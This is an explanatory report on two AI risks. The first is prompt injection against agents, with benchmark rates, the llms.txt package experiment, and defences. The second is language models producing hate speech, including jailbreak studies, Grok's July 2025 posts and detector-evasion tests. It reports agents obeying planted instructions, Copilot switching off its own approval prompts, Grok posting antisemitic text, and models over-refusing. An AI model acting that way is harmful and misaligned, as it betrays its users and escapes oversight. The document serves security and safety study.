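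Once attackers can run code, they can read whatever the application can read, which often includes credentials. Liu and colleagues found that most of the applications kept their OpenAI keys in the server's settings, where any program running under the application's account could find them. An attacker who steals a key can use the paid service at the owner's expense.

Attackers can also install a backdoor on the server. If the operator later fixes the original flaw but misses the backdoor, the attackers still have access.

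A jailbreak normally affects only the attacker's own conversation, but an attacker who controls the server can change the application for every user. On local copies of real applications, Liu and colleagues altered the answers that other users would see and secretly recorded the keys that users entered. The same access would let an attacker collect uploaded files or show a fake login page. These experiments show what an attacker could do, but they don't measure how often such attacks have happened.

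The people who suffer these losses often had no part in the mistake. A framework's developers may write the dangerous function, a small company may build a product on it without knowing the risk, and the company's customers may lose their data. The company pays for the clean-up and any use of its stolen keys.

The first victim of an attack on a personal agent is usually its user. If the user is a software developer, their account may hold private source code and passwords for an employer's systems, so the damage can quickly spread to the employer.

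Maloyan and Namiot (2026), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants*, list five possible goals of an attack on a coding assistant: stealing data, inserting malicious code, gaining higher privileges, disrupting work and keeping access for later. One attack can make another possible. Before Microsoft patched the flaw in August 2025, planted text could get GitHub Copilot to change its own settings so that it no longer asked the developer before acting.

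Inserting malicious code could do the most widespread damage. If an assistant adds a backdoor to a program and the developer publishes it, everyone who installs the program is exposed, including people who have never used an AI tool.

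## How often does prompt injection succeed, and what limits the damage?

In tests from 2026, prompt injection succeeded between 0% and more than 90% of the time, depending on the model, the task and the number of attempts. Developers have made the best models much harder to hijack, but no training method guarantees that an agent will ignore a planted instruction. The damage from a successful attack depends on what the agent can access and do.

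### How researchers measure success

In most tests, researchers run an agent on a harmless task, such as fixing a bug in a program, then run it again with a hostile instruction planted in something it will read. The attack success rate is the share of attacked runs in which the agent carries out the planted instruction. The normal runs show how well the agent does its job, since an agent that ignored every file would be safe from planted instructions but couldn't do useful work.

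InjecAgent, a benchmark from 2024, tested 30 agents on 1,054 cases. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reports that attacks on one agent built on GPT-4 succeeded about one time in four, and more often when the attacker reinforced the instruction. InjecAgent only simulated the agents' tools, and each attack took a single step. AgentDojo, also from 2024, gave agents longer tasks and tools for jobs such as email, banking and shopping.

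Newer tests let the agent work on a real computer or in a sealed-off part of one. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) put agents in isolated containers where they could run any command, and combined 40 tasks with 56 kinds of attack. In one attack, a comment in a program contains an instruction to upload the private key that the agent's user needs to log in to other computers.

The researchers scored each run in two ways. A program checked for evidence such as a changed file or a connection to the attacker's address, and a language model read the record of the run and judged whether the planted text had influenced the agent's actions. Noticing or quoting the text alone did not count. Averaged over 19 models, the attack success rate was 19.6% when scored by the language model and 15.4% when scored by the program. Some of the difference probably comes from agents that began to follow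 a planted instruction but did not finish.

No model explicitly refused in more than 1% of runs. When an attack failed, the agent usually just carried on with its task, so in real use its owner might never learn of the attempt.

### Why a low rate can still be dangerous

An attacker who fails can often try again. If each attempt has a chance p of working and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts works is

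1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 1%, an attacker who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting through at least once.

Real attempts aren't independent, as Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6 show. VentureBeat reports that when the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, attackers had succeeded in 78.6% of cases. Independent attempts would have succeeded in 98% of cases after 20 tries, so some cases must have been far more resistant than others. Extra safeguards lowered the 200-attempt figure to 57.1%.

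None of the 200 attempts succeeded against the same model in a restricted coding environment, even without extra safeguards. A company that read only the coding result would badly underestimate the risk of letting the model operate a desktop.

Attackers can also send the same text to many people. If 100,000 assistants process one hostile email and 0.4% of them follow its instructions, the attack has about 400 victims, even though each user's risk was only 0.4%.

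Repeated tests may overstate the risk to a single, well-watched target. In a test, attackers can usually see what failed and adjust. Someone who emails a company's assistant may get no reply, and a few hundred strange messages might alert the company's security staff.

### Rates for current models

The security company PromptArmor has tested the newest models in PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*. It took office tasks from an existing benchmark, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy, and added attacks modelled on ones its staff had found in the real world. The attackers' aims included stealing data and installing ransomware. All models ran at medium effort with k = 5, which normally means five attempts per case. These are some of the results:

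| Model | Developer | Attack success rate | Margin of error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 2.4% | ±2.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 7.6% | ±3.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 10.0% | ±4.2 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 31.4% | ±6.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 33.3% | ±6.7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 50.0% | ±7.1 |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | 91.4% | ±4.0 |

The margins of error for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 overlap so much that their order means little. The drop from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra is too large to be chance. But newer models aren't always safer, since Kimi K3.1 Pro did clearly worse than Kimi K3.

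PromptArmor describes FrontierBreach as the only known benchmark in which any attack on Gemini 4 Carbon has succeeded. If that is right, the model resisted every attack in the other known benchmarks but was still vulnerable to attacks that nobody had yet tried on it.

OpenAI's own results for GPT-5.6 Sol look much better than PromptArmor's. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, an August update put the success rate of indirect attacks at 3.77% for Sol, 3.32% for the related model Terra, and 2.94% for Luna, another related model. Direct attacks on Sol, written by a model that OpenAI had trained to find such weaknesses, succeeded about 0.05% of the time.

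OpenAI's figure for indirect prompt injection against Sol is about a ninth of PromptArmor's. Both figures could be right, because the two organisations used different tasks and attacks, but they don't measure the chance that a real company will suffer a breach. PromptArmor, as a security company, also benefits commercially if agents look unsafe, while OpenAI, as a developer, benefits if they look safe.

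Anthropic's results for its 2026 models also vary by test. Digital Applied (2026) quotes the system card for Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's published report of the model's test results. In a coding test with 200 attempts per scenario, attackers who adapted to the model succeeded 0.41% of the time against Fable 5, compared with 2.09% against Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic adds that the closely related Mythos 5 had the lowest attack success rate yet on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan.

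However, Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* concludes that Mythos 5 and its safeguards have become less effective at blocking prompt injection, and that the card plays this down. Both accounts can be true, since a model can do best on one benchmark and fall behind on another. Anthropic itself reports that Mythos 5 scored better than one older model but worse than another on coding and computer-use safety.

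In tests by Nguyen and colleagues, the attack success rate ranged from 3.2% to 41.9%, depending on the model. Those models are older, with GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 among the most recent. General ability, as measured by a broad knowledge test, correlated only weakly with resistance to attack. Attacks succeeded more often against models that took more steps to finish their normal tasks (a correlation of about 0.5). But there was no such link within a single model, so long tasks are not obviously the cause.

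A large benchmark can also lack variety. In *The Devil is in the Context*, Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026) classified attacks by nine properties, such as whether the user can see the planted text and whether it tries to change the agent's memory. They found that nine existing benchmarks together left 13% of the possible pairs of properties untested. When they altered 40 AgentDojo cases to cover other properties, some attacks that had failed in the original versions succeeded.

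### Demonstrations on deployed systems

The most striking evidence from companies' own networks comes from an experiment with llms.txt files. Jeremy Howard proposed these files in 2024 to give AI agents a short guide to a website's contents. A software company's file may tell an agent to install a package, which is ready-made code that developers download by name from a public registry. If nobody has registered that name, anyone can claim it and choose what code gets installed.

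The Israeli startup Pandex searched sites belonging to defence contractors, Fortune 500 companies and large technology firms for references to unregistered packages and web addresses. Schneier on Security's *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (2026) reports that Pandex found 8,265 files on 6,214 domains, and that 120 of the files contained such references. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers easily trick Fortune-500 companies' AI agents into running arbitrary code* gives 8,565 files and 237 bad references. The counts of 120 files and 237 references can both be right, since one file can contain several bad references, but the total numbers of files conflict, perhaps because of a mistyped digit.

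Pandex registered a handful of the names and published packages that only contacted its server and recorded which programs had started the installation. The first contact came after four minutes. A machine at a Fortune 500 company made contact within an hour, and a few dozen more responses followed from large companies and startups. Schneier on Security names Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Nous Research's Hermes among the agents involved.

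This was remote code execution on real companies' machines, though the code was harmless. The success rate cannot be calculated because nobody knows how many agents read the files and installed nothing. Some of the machines may also have been disposable test environments with nothing worth stealing.

The experiment also fits the definition of prompt injection only loosely, because the websites' owners had written the instructions in good faith and Pandex changed only what the package names led to. A detector that searches for hostile text would have found nothing, and an agent trained to follow only legitimate instructions could still have installed the package. A human developer who trusted the same page might also have installed it, but would probably have taken longer.

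webhosting.today's *The file nobody watches* (2026) gives a reason not to exaggerate the danger from llms.txt in particular. Website logs show that programs rarely request the file, and Google says that no AI system formally uses it. An attacker needs only one agent that happens to read it, but far more agents read ordinary web pages and code libraries.

In July 2026, four research teams published attacks on agents within about ten days. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes one by Manifold Security against Claude for Chrome, an assistant that works inside a web browser. Another browser extension could fake a user's click and make the assistant read the user's Gmail, documents and calendar. The attack would work only if the victim had already installed the hostile extension, and they would see no warning if they had also let the assistant act without asking. The assistant's software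 never checked that the click was real, so the attack, as with the packages, didn't need planted text to fool the model.

AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* describes an attack that relies on planted text. The attack made Claude Code and Codex run the researchers' code when someone asked the agents to check an outside software library for security problems. It worked in the agents' automatic modes with standard settings. People checking whether the library was safe would be most at risk.

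### What real attackers have done

There is much less evidence of criminal attacks than of successful demonstrations. Pandex examined llms.txt files and found one case in which someone had already used the trick with real malware. *AIエージェント向け「llms.txt」にサプライチェーンリスク* (三村, 2026) reports that the malicious package was on npm, the main registry for JavaScript code, and was connected with Clerk, which makes login software. This shows that someone other than a researcher had prepared an attack, but not how many people it harmed.

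A much larger survey, Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* (2026), reports prompt injections in only a few of the 584,107 files it covers. Some of these may be jokes or experiments, and a planted instruction can cause harm only if an agent reads and obeys it.

None of this evidence shows how often criminals succeed. Victims may not notice a hijacked agent, particularly if it also finishes the task they gave it, and companies have little reason to publicise such losses. The small number of known cases is therefore weak evidence that attacks are rare. It also can't be used to turn a 10% success rate in a laboratory into an estimate of how many companies have lost data.

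### Defences that lower the success rate

Training, warnings in the prompt and programs that inspect what the agent reads all make an attack less likely to succeed, but they don't reduce the harm the agent can do if one succeeds.

Nguyen and colleagues compared several such defences on a set of cases where attacks succeeded unusually often. Without a defence, the success rate was 58.2%. Adding protective instructions to the agent's prompt cut it to 14.3% but made some models worse at their normal tasks. Guard models, separate models that check text for danger, reduced the rate only to about 44%. Many guard models learned to recognise harmful conversations, which look quite different from an instruction buried in a configuration file.

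Prompt injection is also hard to detect because the same sentence can be an attack or a proper instruction, depending on what the user asked for. Chang and colleagues use the example of a document that contains the sentence "Send the completed report to the address below." The agent should send the report if the user asked it to carry out the document's instructions, but not if the user asked for a summary. No detector can distinguish these cases from the document alone.

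Weak tests can also make these defences look better than they are. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 78 papers on attacks and defences. In 14 of the 37 attack papers, a program searches for wording that works, but researchers still test most defences against attacks that people wrote by hand. A defence can do well against a fixed list of attacks and fail once an attacker adapts to the defence. Nguyen and colleagues cite another 2026 study in which attackers succeeded more than 8,000 times in total and against all 13 models tested, some of which had their developers' defences switched on.

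### Defences that limit the consequences

Other defences assume that the model will sometimes obey the attacker. Suppose a coding agent reads the comment telling it to upload its user's private key, and tries to do so. Ordinary software around the model can still prevent the theft in several ways.

Least privilege means giving the agent only the access its task requires. Fixing a bug in one program rarely requires a key to other computers, so the developer can keep the key somewhere the agent cannot read. The agent then cannot upload the key, even if the comment tells it to.

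Isolation means running the agent in a closed environment, such as a container with no internet access. The agent might find a key there but could not send it anywhere. Isolation also limits the damage when an attacker gets code to run, as in the Flowise and AutoJack cases, because the code stays inside the container unless a flaw in the container lets it escape.

Information-flow controls label each piece of text as trusted or untrusted according to its source, and track what the untrusted text might have influenced. In this example, they would record that the agent had read an outsider's comment and block any later attempt to send files out, whether or not the comment was recognised as hostile.

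When human approval is required, the agent must ask before it takes a risky step. A developer who sees a request to upload a private key will probably refuse it.

These protections are stronger than a low success rate because persuasive wording cannot get around them. A container without an internet connection blocks the millionth attempt as reliably as the first. But each has limits that an attacker can exploit:

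- An agent that publishes software needs a password or key to do so, and an attacker who controls it can misuse that access.
- Information-flow controls do not stop a hostile message from a source that the system trusts, such as a dishonest colleague. Chang and colleagues add that an agent may save a planted rule in its memory and later treat it as trusted guidance.
- A person who approves actions may not see the text that prompted them. Syed and colleagues also mention approval fatigue, in which people who face constant requests start to accept them without reading.

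Defences can make an agent much less useful. Wang and colleagues tested eight defences on tasks where the agent has to act on what it finds, for example by following a configuration file. Defences that control the agent's actions raised its running cost to as much as three times normal, or stopped it too early to complete complex tasks. Defences that only filter text cost less to run but gave no reliable protection. None of the eight combined strong security, understandable decisions, good performance and speed.

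Many of these defences had appeared not to hurt performance on older benchmarks, where the user's request contains everything the agent needs to know. An agent can complete such tasks while ignoring any instructions in outside documents. But an agent asked to install a program by following its manual has to obey at least some of the manual's instructions.

### Can system design contain a flaw that training can't remove?

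The evidence from 2026 mostly supports David C's view that prompt injection may never be fully preventable. Success rates for some developers' models have fallen a great deal, but some attacks still succeeded against the best current model in PromptArmor's test. The example of the report and the address suggests that even a model that read perfectly would need to know what the user had authorised.

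A future model might be reliable enough that the remaining risk is acceptable for most purposes, just as people already trust human assistants who can be fooled by a clever email. But an attacker who finds wording that fools one copy of a model can use it against every other copy, whereas a trick that works on one employee may fail on the next.

Good design seems able to limit the damage from prompt injection when a model has a narrow job. If a model summarises product reviews and has no tools, the worst result is a misleading summary. Design offers much less protection for a general assistant that reads strangers' messages, has access to private files and can send email. Removing any one of these abilities would block the obvious way to steal the files, but it would also make the assistant much less useful. If the owner keeps all three, the files' safety depends largely on how well the model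 resists attack and whether someone reads each outgoing message.

The choice is often less stark for coding agents. A company could let its agents install packages only from an approved list, which would have blocked Pandex's packages even if every agent had tried to install them. Developers would then have to wait for a reviewer to approve each new package, and the reviewer would need to check more than whether its name appears in official documentation.

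## How do language models come to generate hate speech, and at what scale?

Language models learn hateful language and stereotypes from their training text, and they can reproduce them by four routes:

| Route | Who wants hateful text? | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Unrequested output | Nobody | Associations the model learned from its training text |
| Requested output | A user | Refusal training that is missing, weak or circumvented |
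| Purpose-built model | Whoever trains or configures it | Extra training or special instructions |
| Failed safeguards | Not the company running the service | A fault in the service's instructions or filters |

The routes can overlap. *LLM Harms* (Chen, Atkinson and colleagues, 2025) similarly separates the harms of a model's ordinary output from the deliberate creation of harmful content.

Figures on hate speech depend heavily on what researchers count. *HateBench* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses the United Nations' definition, which covers any communication that attacks or demeans people because of their religion, ethnicity, gender or another part of their identity. Other studies count "toxic" language or violent words. Those counts can include text that isn't hate speech, such as a furious restaurant review, and omit hate speech written in polite language.

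### Hateful text that nobody asked for

A model learns to predict whatever is in its training text, including abuse. If insults often follow a certain phrase in that text, the model assigns some probability to an insult after that phrase. Even an unlikely insult will eventually appear if enough people use the model.

In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) measured how often language models generate toxic text. They took about 100,000 sentences from web pages, cut each in half, and had language models continue the first half 25 times. The models were GPT-1, GPT-2, GPT-3 and two settings of the model CTRL. They scored each continuation for toxicity with Google's Perspective, a commercial moderation tool that defines toxicity as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" likely to drive people out of a discussion.

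When the opening was not toxic, the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 was between 44% and 60%, depending on the model. If every continuation carried the same risk, a 50% chance over 25 continuations would mean a risk of about 2.7% for each. The true average risk per continuation is somewhat higher, because some openings are much riskier than others.

The researchers deliberately chose half of their sentences from those that Perspective rated as toxic, so these openings were not typical of ordinary writing, and at least a third of the "non-toxic" ones were the first halves of toxic sentences. A model that continued them in a toxic way was often correctly predicting that the original sentence became toxic.

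Perspective also makes mistakes. The researchers agreed with it on 80% of a sample of GPT-2's output, and they cite evidence that such tools overrate the toxicity of text that mentions minorities or is written in African American English.

GPT-2's training data contained plenty of abuse for the model to learn from. About 4.3% of the documents scored as toxic, even though OpenAI had excluded links from a list of offensive Reddit communities. At least 4,000 of the training documents had also appeared in a white nationalist community that Reddit later banned.

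To test whether training text causes toxic output, Gehman and colleagues trained copies of GPT-2 further on about 150,000 web documents, either toxic or non-toxic. They also tried banning a list of slurs and swear words. These are the chances of at least one toxic text in 25:

| Version of GPT-2 | No opening | Non-toxic opening | Toxic opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 33% | 48% | 88% |
| With banned words | 27% | 43% | 81% |
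| Trained further on non-toxic text | 9% | 23% | 59% |
| Trained further on toxic text | 93% | 77% | 96% |

Further training could make the model more or less toxic, but training on cleaner text did not erase the toxic language it had already learned. The word list did little to reduce toxicity. The most effective method steered the model away from toxic wording as it generated text. This cut the toxicity rate for non-toxic openings to 17%, but each text took 14 seconds to generate instead of 0.2.

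### Muslims and violence in GPT-3

A model can also treat groups differently without using any abusive words. In *Persistent Anti-Muslim Bias in Large Language Models*, Abid, Farooqi and Zou (2021) had GPT-3 complete a neutral, unfinished sentence about two Muslims 100 times. Sixty-six of the completions contained words linked to violence, compared with about 15% when the sentence was about Christians.

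In a separate test of analogies, GPT-3 matched "Muslim" with "terrorist" 23% of the time and "Jewish" with "money" 5% of the time. The violent stories varied in setting and weapon, so the model was not simply repeating memorised headlines. Adding a sentence that praised Muslims reduced violent completions to 46% on average, and to 20% with the six most effective adjectives.

Counting keywords is crude. The list included "shot", and in one of the paper's sample outputs the characters order shots of vodka. A story in which Muslims were the victims of an attack would also count. But the same flaws affect the counts for every religion, so the gap between Muslims and Christians is better evidence than the 66% figure alone.

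Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney (2023), in *Muslim-Violence Bias Persists in Debiased GPT Models*, repeated the experiment with InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had retrained on human ratings. They used stricter scoring, in which people checked whether the text blamed the characters for a crime. InstructGPT produced few violent completions and showed only a weak bias, but the rate of violent completions rose several-fold when the researchers replaced the word "Muslim" with common Muslim names.

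A likely explanation is that the human raters penalised open statements about Muslims, so training reduced the bias for the word "Muslim" but left the model's associations with the names. The improvement partly reversed in ChatGPT, which showed a much stronger bias than InstructGPT when the text said "Muslim", though still a weaker one than the original study had found in GPT-3.

### Stereotypes about Jews

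Michael Gilead and Gal Gutman looked for subtler associations in their 2026 study, *From Myth to Model*. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli study finds that AI regurgitates antisemitic stereotypes*, GPT-4 Turbo made up 252 names, half of them Jewish, and wrote a short biography for each. The researchers then removed the signs of religion and had AI systems rate the characters.

Characters originally given Jewish names were rated as more competent, privileged, dominant and obsessive, but less warm and likeable. The same pattern appeared with DeepSeek-V3 and Mistral. Tel Aviv University's *What's in a Name?* (2026) reports that hundreds of Americans also noticed it when they read the biographies without the names, so the pattern did not come only from the AI raters.

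None of this output was openly antisemitic, and most of it would not count as hate speech under the UN definition. The researchers worry that the combination of power and coldness resembles an old antisemitic caricature. However, GPT-4 Turbo had been told to write as a novelist skilled at matching names to character traits, a prompt very likely to produce stereotypes. The study therefore shows which associations the model has, but not how often they would appear in a routine task. All three models are also well behind current ones.

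### Hate speech on request

Post-training teaches a model to refuse requests for abusive text but doesn't remove its ability to write hate speech, so a jailbreak can still make the model produce it.

Shen and colleagues tested six models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Vicuna, Baichuan2, Dolly2 and OPT. They requested text about 34 identity groups, defined by race, religion, origin, gender, sexual orientation or disability. Half of the requests were for negative text and half for positive or neutral text. The researchers sent each request three times without a jailbreak and three times with each of two jailbreaks, which produced 11,016 responses.

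At least two people labelled each response, and a third settled disagreements. They found 3,641 hateful texts, 4,197 that were not hateful and 3,178 refusals. About 9% of the responses were hateful without a jailbreak, compared with 45% with one.

Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026), in *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, repeated this with the same six models and three newer ones. Each model gave 1,836 responses:

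| Model | Hateful texts, original study | Hateful texts, repeat study |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1,079 | 455 |
| GPT-4 | 321 | 0 |
| Vicuna | 703 | 874 |
| Baichuan2 | 677 | 873 |
| Dolly2 | 551 | 857 |
| OPT | 310 | 742 |
| GPT-5-nano | Not tested | 0 |
| GPT-OSS | Not tested | 0 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | Not tested | 1,253 |

The zeros are encouraging, but they show only that two old, well-known jailbreaks no longer work on these models. Someone who wants hate speech can choose another model, such as Mistral-7B-Instruct, which anyone can download and which refused only six of the 1,836 requests.

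OPT's apparent rise calls for some caution, because both teams used the same version of the model. The second team used GPT-5-mini to label the texts and checked a sample by hand. In that sample, GPT-5-mini's labels differed from the human labels for 36% of OPT's output, mostly because it labeled harmless text as hateful. There were no disagreements for the two newer OpenAI models.

Refusal training also protects some groups more than others. *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor* (2026) reports a test of five models, using joke requests that differed only in who was mocking whom. Four of the models refused more often when a thin person was mocking a fat person than the other way round. The measured imbalance was 43.8% for GPT-4o and zero for Grok 4. A model's refusals on behalf of one group therefore don't reliably predict how it treats another,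 though some people would defend this difference because fat people probably face more mockery.

Models can also refuse too much. In *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*, Im, Yuan and Färber (2026) asked nine models to rewrite hateful text so that it was no longer offensive. The models often refused, especially when the text was very toxic or targeted people's nationality, religion or political ideology. Their refusals seem to depend partly on whether the text contains hateful words, regardless of what the user wants done with it.

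### Models made to produce hate speech

Anyone who has a model's weights can train it further on hateful text. In the GPT-2 experiment, a little further training on toxic web pages raised the model's chance of producing toxic text without a prompt from 33% to 93%. The best-known public case is GPT-4chan, whose bots made about 15,000 posts in one day on the message board that had supplied its training text.

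Instructions alone can be enough to make a language model generate hate speech. OpenAI lets users publish customised versions of ChatGPT, and Shen and colleagues found one called "Hate", described as "A bot that hates everything." When asked for a Facebook post, it wrote a hateful one. Its creator had not changed the model's weights, so any refusal training was still in place but did not prevent the post.

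### Grok in July 2025

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, replies publicly to users of his social network, X. On 8 July 2025 it praised Adolf Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks. CBS News reports that one exchange began with a screenshot of an account that seemed to celebrate the deaths of white children in Texas floods. Grok gave the account's owner a Jewish-sounding name, apparently a fictional one taken from far-right trolls, and linked such surnames with hatred of white people. It sometimes corrected the name and then repeated the accusations in the same conversation.

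The U.S. Senate's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025) states that Grok repeated one neo-Nazi trope more than 100 times in an hour.

xAI apologised that Friday, and Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes its explanation at length. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, an update had mistakenly added some outdated instructions. These told Grok to be unafraid of offending people, to match the tone of the post it was answering and to keep its replies engaging. In a hateful thread, Grok therefore continued in the same vein.

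xAI says the update was live for 16 hours, which would mean until about 6 p.m. Eastern time on 8 July. PolitiFact reports that Grok began disowning its earlier posts at around that time.

Grok's hate speech was a failure of a deployed service's safeguards, as with the Lee Luda chatbot. Grok's instructions did not ask for hate speech, so it was not purpose-built to produce it. Some users tried to provoke it, but Engadget notes that it also made Nazi references unprompted.

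xAI's statement blames the instructions, but Musk also blamed the model. On 12 July he wrote that he had spent hours trying to solve the problem through the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level", according to Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler*. The two explanations are compatible. An instruction to match a thread's tone is much more dangerous if the model readily produces extremist text.

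xAI probably had no adequate final check on Grok's posts either. On the day of the posts, it announced that it had "taken action to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X". A working filter of that kind would have stopped many of the posts, whatever had caused them.

Grok had a similar failure in May, before the July posts, when it kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification."

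### How the major chatbots compare

The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, has run two large comparisons of language models. For *Generating Hate* (2025), the ADL asked each of four models 8,600 times how far it agreed with statements about Jews and Israel.

ADL's *Six Leading AI Models Show Varied Ability to Detect and Counter Antisemitism* (2026) reports a broader test, run between August and October 2025. It covered more than 25,000 chats, including open questions, longer conversations, images and requests to summarise documents. The testers behaved like average users and did not try to break the models' safeguards.

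JNS's *Early enough to stop artificial intelligence from having social media's Jew-hatred problem* lists six models' overall scores out of 100: Claude 80, ChatGPT 57, DeepSeek 50, Gemini 49, Llama 31 and Grok 21. Models scored higher if they refused an antisemitic request and explained why.

A score of 21 therefore doesn't mean that 79% of Grok's answers were hateful. A model could lose points for summarising a conspiracy theory accurately without adding that it was false. The score also depends partly on where ADL draws the line between antisemitism and criticism of Zionism, which many people dispute.

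Some failures were much clearer. When given a fairly straightforward request for a YouTube script, some models claimed that Jewish-controlled banks were behind every major economic collapse.

On average, the models did best on survey questions and worst on document summaries. The first comparison used only survey-style questions, so it may have overstated how well its four models did in ordinary use. Developers have released several newer models since the second test, so its ranking may no longer hold.

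### How well detectors recognise generated hate speech

Social networks use automatic detectors to find hate speech, and developers use them to clean training data and test models. Most detectors were trained on human-written text, so Shen and colleagues checked whether they also work on text from language models. They ran eight detectors on the 7,838 model responses that were not refusals.

In the table, precision is the share of flagged texts that really were hateful, and recall is the share of hateful texts that the detector flagged. The F1 score combines the two:

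F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The published F1 averages the scores for hateful and harmless text, so it differs slightly from an F1 calculated from the other two columns.

| Detector | F1 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| TweetHate | 0.864 | 0.892 | 0.808 |
| Moderation (OpenAI) | 0.852 | 0.807 | 0.896 |
| LFTW (Meta) | 0.825 | 0.793 | 0.845 |
| Perspective (Google) | 0.821 | 0.774 | 0.867 |
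| HSBERT | 0.785 | 0.715 | 0.895 |
| Detoxify, original | 0.782 | 0.724 | 0.858 |
| BERT-HateXplain | 0.755 | 0.704 | 0.814 |
| Detoxify, unbiased | 0.730 | 0.691 | 0.760 |

Most detectors did better on this text than on a collection of posts by people. Perspective, for instance, scored 0.679 on the human posts.

All eight detectors did worse on text from GPT-4 than from GPT-3.5. Perspective's F1 fell from 0.878 to 0.621, and Shen and colleagues conclude that existing detectors struggle to identify hate speech from newer models.

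The paper's own figures suggest that Perspective, at least, had a different problem, which was flagging harmless texts as hate speech. GPT-4 swore in 53% of its harmless texts, compared with 17% for GPT-3.5, and Perspective classified only 46.3% of those harmless GPT-4 texts correctly. With that many false alarms, Perspective could have reached its F1 score of 0.621 only by catching about 98% of GPT-4's hate speech. A platform that relied on it would have missed very little hate speech but removed many harmless texts that contained swearing.

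### Modelled hate campaigns

A hate campaign is a coordinated effort to flood a person or group with abuse. Shen and colleagues modelled an automated one, in which a language model writes the abuse and the attacker alters it until a platform's detector no longer flags it. The attacker can see the detector's decisions and scores, but not how it works.

The researchers took 120 generated texts that the detectors Perspective, Moderation and TweetHate had all flagged, and altered them to avoid being flagged again. With the most effective method, between 96.6% and 97.5% of the texts evaded detection, depending on the detector.

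These rates exaggerate the danger because some of the altered texts were less hateful than the originals. People who read a small sample judged that 73.3% of the texts altered to evade Perspective were still as hateful as before. A more careful version of the method got 85.2% of texts past Perspective, and 95.4% of those were still as hateful. These figures imply that about 81% of the texts would have reached readers without becoming less hateful.

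An attacker who sends a platform hundreds of nearly identical texts is easy to notice. In a second scenario, the attacker prepared each text elsewhere and sent it to the platform's detector only once, and between 21% and 51% of the texts got through. The paper reports that preparation was also 13 to 21 times faster, but this figure applies to Perspective and Moderation. For TweetHate, the approach saved little or no time.

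The repeat study broadly confirmed these results, although Becker and colleagues think bias in the dataset made the original figures slightly too high. OpenAI's newer moderation tool resisted the altered texts slightly better than the old one.

Neither team ran a campaign on a real social network. Platforms can also limit how often an account posts, look for groups of accounts that act together and have people review reports. The experiments show that a detector is a weak defence by itself, but they don't show how many hateful posts would get past all of these measures.

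### The cost and scale of mass production

Both papers on HateBench state that language models make hate speech much cheaper to produce, but neither measures the saving. Shen and colleagues mainly mean that an attacker needs less effort and preparation time, and they give no monetary figure.

The text itself must be very cheap to generate. Becker and colleagues list a budget of $15 for the model that labelled their texts, which is about a tenth of a cent for each of the more than 16,000 texts. Writing a text of similar length probably costs about as little. An attacker would still need accounts that the platform doesn't block and an audience that sees the posts, and neither paper includes an estimate of those costs.

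Researchers now generate hate speech in bulk to train and test detectors. For *PersonaHate* (2026), eight models wrote roughly 790,000 texts about 34 identity groups. Six other models judged the texts, and at least four of the six rated 109,788 of them (13.9%) as hateful. That is 30 times as many hateful texts as in the 2025 dataset, though no person checked most of the labels the way Shen's team did.

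These totals measure how much hate speech models can produce, not how much of it people see. Large hate campaigns also happened before language models worked well. Shen and colleagues cite a count of 19,253 antisemitic tweets sent to journalists during the 2016 US presidential campaign. Measuring how much language models have added would require identifying machine-written posts on real platforms, which none of these studies attempted.

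## What harm does generated hate speech do to the groups it targets?

Hate speech can distress the people it targets, may make other readers more prejudiced, and probably contributes to some violent attacks. Nearly all the evidence for these effects comes from hate speech that people wrote. Generated hate speech can do the same harm only if each step in a chain occurs, and the evidence is much better for some steps than for others:

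1. Someone generates hateful content. Experiments have shown this thousands of times.
2. They post it. Monitoring groups have found plenty of examples, but these don't reveal what share of online hate is generated.
3. The post survives moderation. Removal rates are available only for small, selected samples.
4. People see it. View counts show how often, but not who the viewers were.
5. It changes how they feel or act. The evidence is mixed, and little of it concerns generated content.

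### Generated hate on social media in 2025 and 2026

CyberWell's *AI-Generated Antisemitism* (May 2026) describes 307 AI-generated posts from Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. CyberWell is a nonprofit that presses platforms to enforce their rules against antisemitism. The posts date from January 2025 to February 2026 and had more than 30 million views and 2.6 million likes.

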